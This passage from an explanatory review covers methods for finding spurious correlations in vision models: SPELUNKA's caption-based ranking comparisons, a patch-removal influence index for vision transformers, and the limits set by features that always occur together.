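Some uses of a model have no right answers to check. If someone searches a photo collection for "person", every photograph of a person is a correct result, but the model may still rank some people higher than others. Parent and colleagues designed SPELUNKA to find such differences in ranking. One model writes a caption for each image, and another extracts objects and descriptions from the captions. SPELUNKA merges terms with the same meaning, such as "TV" and "television", then compares each term's frequency in the top-ranked images with its frequency in the whole collection.

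The captions contain mistakes, but Parent and colleagues prove that mistakes need not change the direction of the result. On average,

observed difference = (*α* − *β*) × true difference,

where *α* is the share of images with a feature whose captions mention it, and *β* is the share of images without the feature whose captions mention it anyway. Suppose smiles are 20 points more common among the top images, *α* is 70% and *β* is 10%. The captions will then show a difference of 12 points.

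The proof assumes that *α* and *β* are the same for the top images as for the rest, which may not be true. Suppose half the people smile in both the top images and the whole collection, but captions mention 90% of the smiles in the top images and only 60% in the whole collection, perhaps because the top images are clearer. SPELUNKA would then report a 15-point difference in how often people smile, even though the rates are the same.

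In a search for "person" on FairFace, a collection of face photographs, the model AIMv2 favored Asian women by 18.7 points, Asian men by 16.9 and smiling people by 12.3. Parent and colleagues repeated the search on another collection, using several models. Of the 15 differences they could compare, 14 had the same direction in both collections, which suggests that most of them come from the models and not from one set of photographs. But some were much smaller in the second collection. One version of CLIP favored images with shirts by 6.1 points in the first and 0.4 in the second.

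They also tested SPELUNKA on a feature they had planted. They turned half of a set of television photographs gray and searched for "expensive". None of the top 20 images was gray, which would happen by chance about once in a million searches, and SPELUNKA identified "black-and-white" as the feature with the strongest effect. This is one clear success, but it does not show how many false finds to expect.

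The paper's headline result, an average AUC of 0.93, measures how well SPELUNKA's terms predict which images rank near the top, not whether those terms are shortcuts. A screen, for example, might predict the top results for "TV" very well without being a shortcut. Parent and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not assess whether an association is harmful or relevant, so somebody has to review the list.

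### Measuring reliance on what lies outside the object

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, start from a trained model's predictions on individual images. The vision transformers they studied split each image into 196 patches. Their method removes one patch at a time and records how much the probability of the correct class falls, which they call the patch's influence. It then compares patches inside and outside a box that a person has drawn around the object:

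index = (largest influence outside the box) / (largest influence inside the box).

Suppose a model gives "duck" a probability of 90%. Removing one patch of water lowers this to 78%, while removing the most important patch of the duck lowers it to 84%. The index is the ratio of the two drops, 12/6 = 2. Any value above 1 means the most influential patch lies outside the box.

This method involves changing the input and observing the result, whereas the saliency maps discussed earlier rely on gradients. Painting over part of an image can introduce a new cue. ResNet-50, for example, misclassified a partly masked panda as a soccer ball. The method avoids this problem because a vision transformer can process an image with a patch removed rather than painted over.

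Kang and colleagues tested three versions of the same network on ImageNet, leaving out images in which the object filled nearly the whole frame. For correctly classified images, the average index was 0.64 for the version trained with labels, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE. DINO and MAE first learned from images without labels. The training method can therefore change how much a network relies on the surroundings. For images that at least one network misclassified, the averages were higher, between 0.83 and 0.94.

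A model can have a high index without using a shortcut. Three of the highest-scoring classes were "space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball", whose objects often occupy only a patch or two. The rest of the keyboard is reasonable evidence that an object is a space bar, even though it lies outside the object's box. Small objects may also score higher by chance, since the largest of 190 influences will tend to exceed the largest of six even if all are random. When the researchers reviewed several hundred high-scoring images, they found watermarks and people in sports scenes, but also boxes that missed part of the object. They did not measure how often a high index indicated a shortcut, because they had no dataset in which the shortcuts were known.

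The method could also miss a shortcut that covers a large area. If a lake fills 100 patches, removing one leaves 99 that still show water, so each patch may have little influence even if the lake as a whole determines the answer.

### Features that always occur together

When every waterbird in a dataset is on water and every landbird is on land, the bird and the background have the same statistical relationship to the label. G-AUDIT would give both the same utility, and collecting more images from the same source would not help tell them apart.

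UNMASK's two-proportion test has the same problem with the phrase "nobody is" in SNLI. The test needs examples that contain the phrase but are not labeled "contradiction", and the training set has none.

Rewriting sentences and removing patches can partly overcome this by creating inputs that the dataset lacks. Removing the lake from a picture while keeping the duck shows whether a trained model depends on the lake, but not what the label is supposed to mean. In the GALS experiment described earlier, a network could learn to recognize either birds or landscapes from the same images and labels, depending on the phrases the researchers supplied.

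For birds, this outside knowledge is easy to provide. A person can say that the label refers to the animal, or photograph a duck in a forest and label it. Providing it is harder when experts don't know the answer. If two mutations occurred together in every tumor in a dataset, no analysis of those tumors could show which one made a drug work. Researchers would have to find tumors with only one of the mutations, or alter one mutation in the laboratory and retest the drug.
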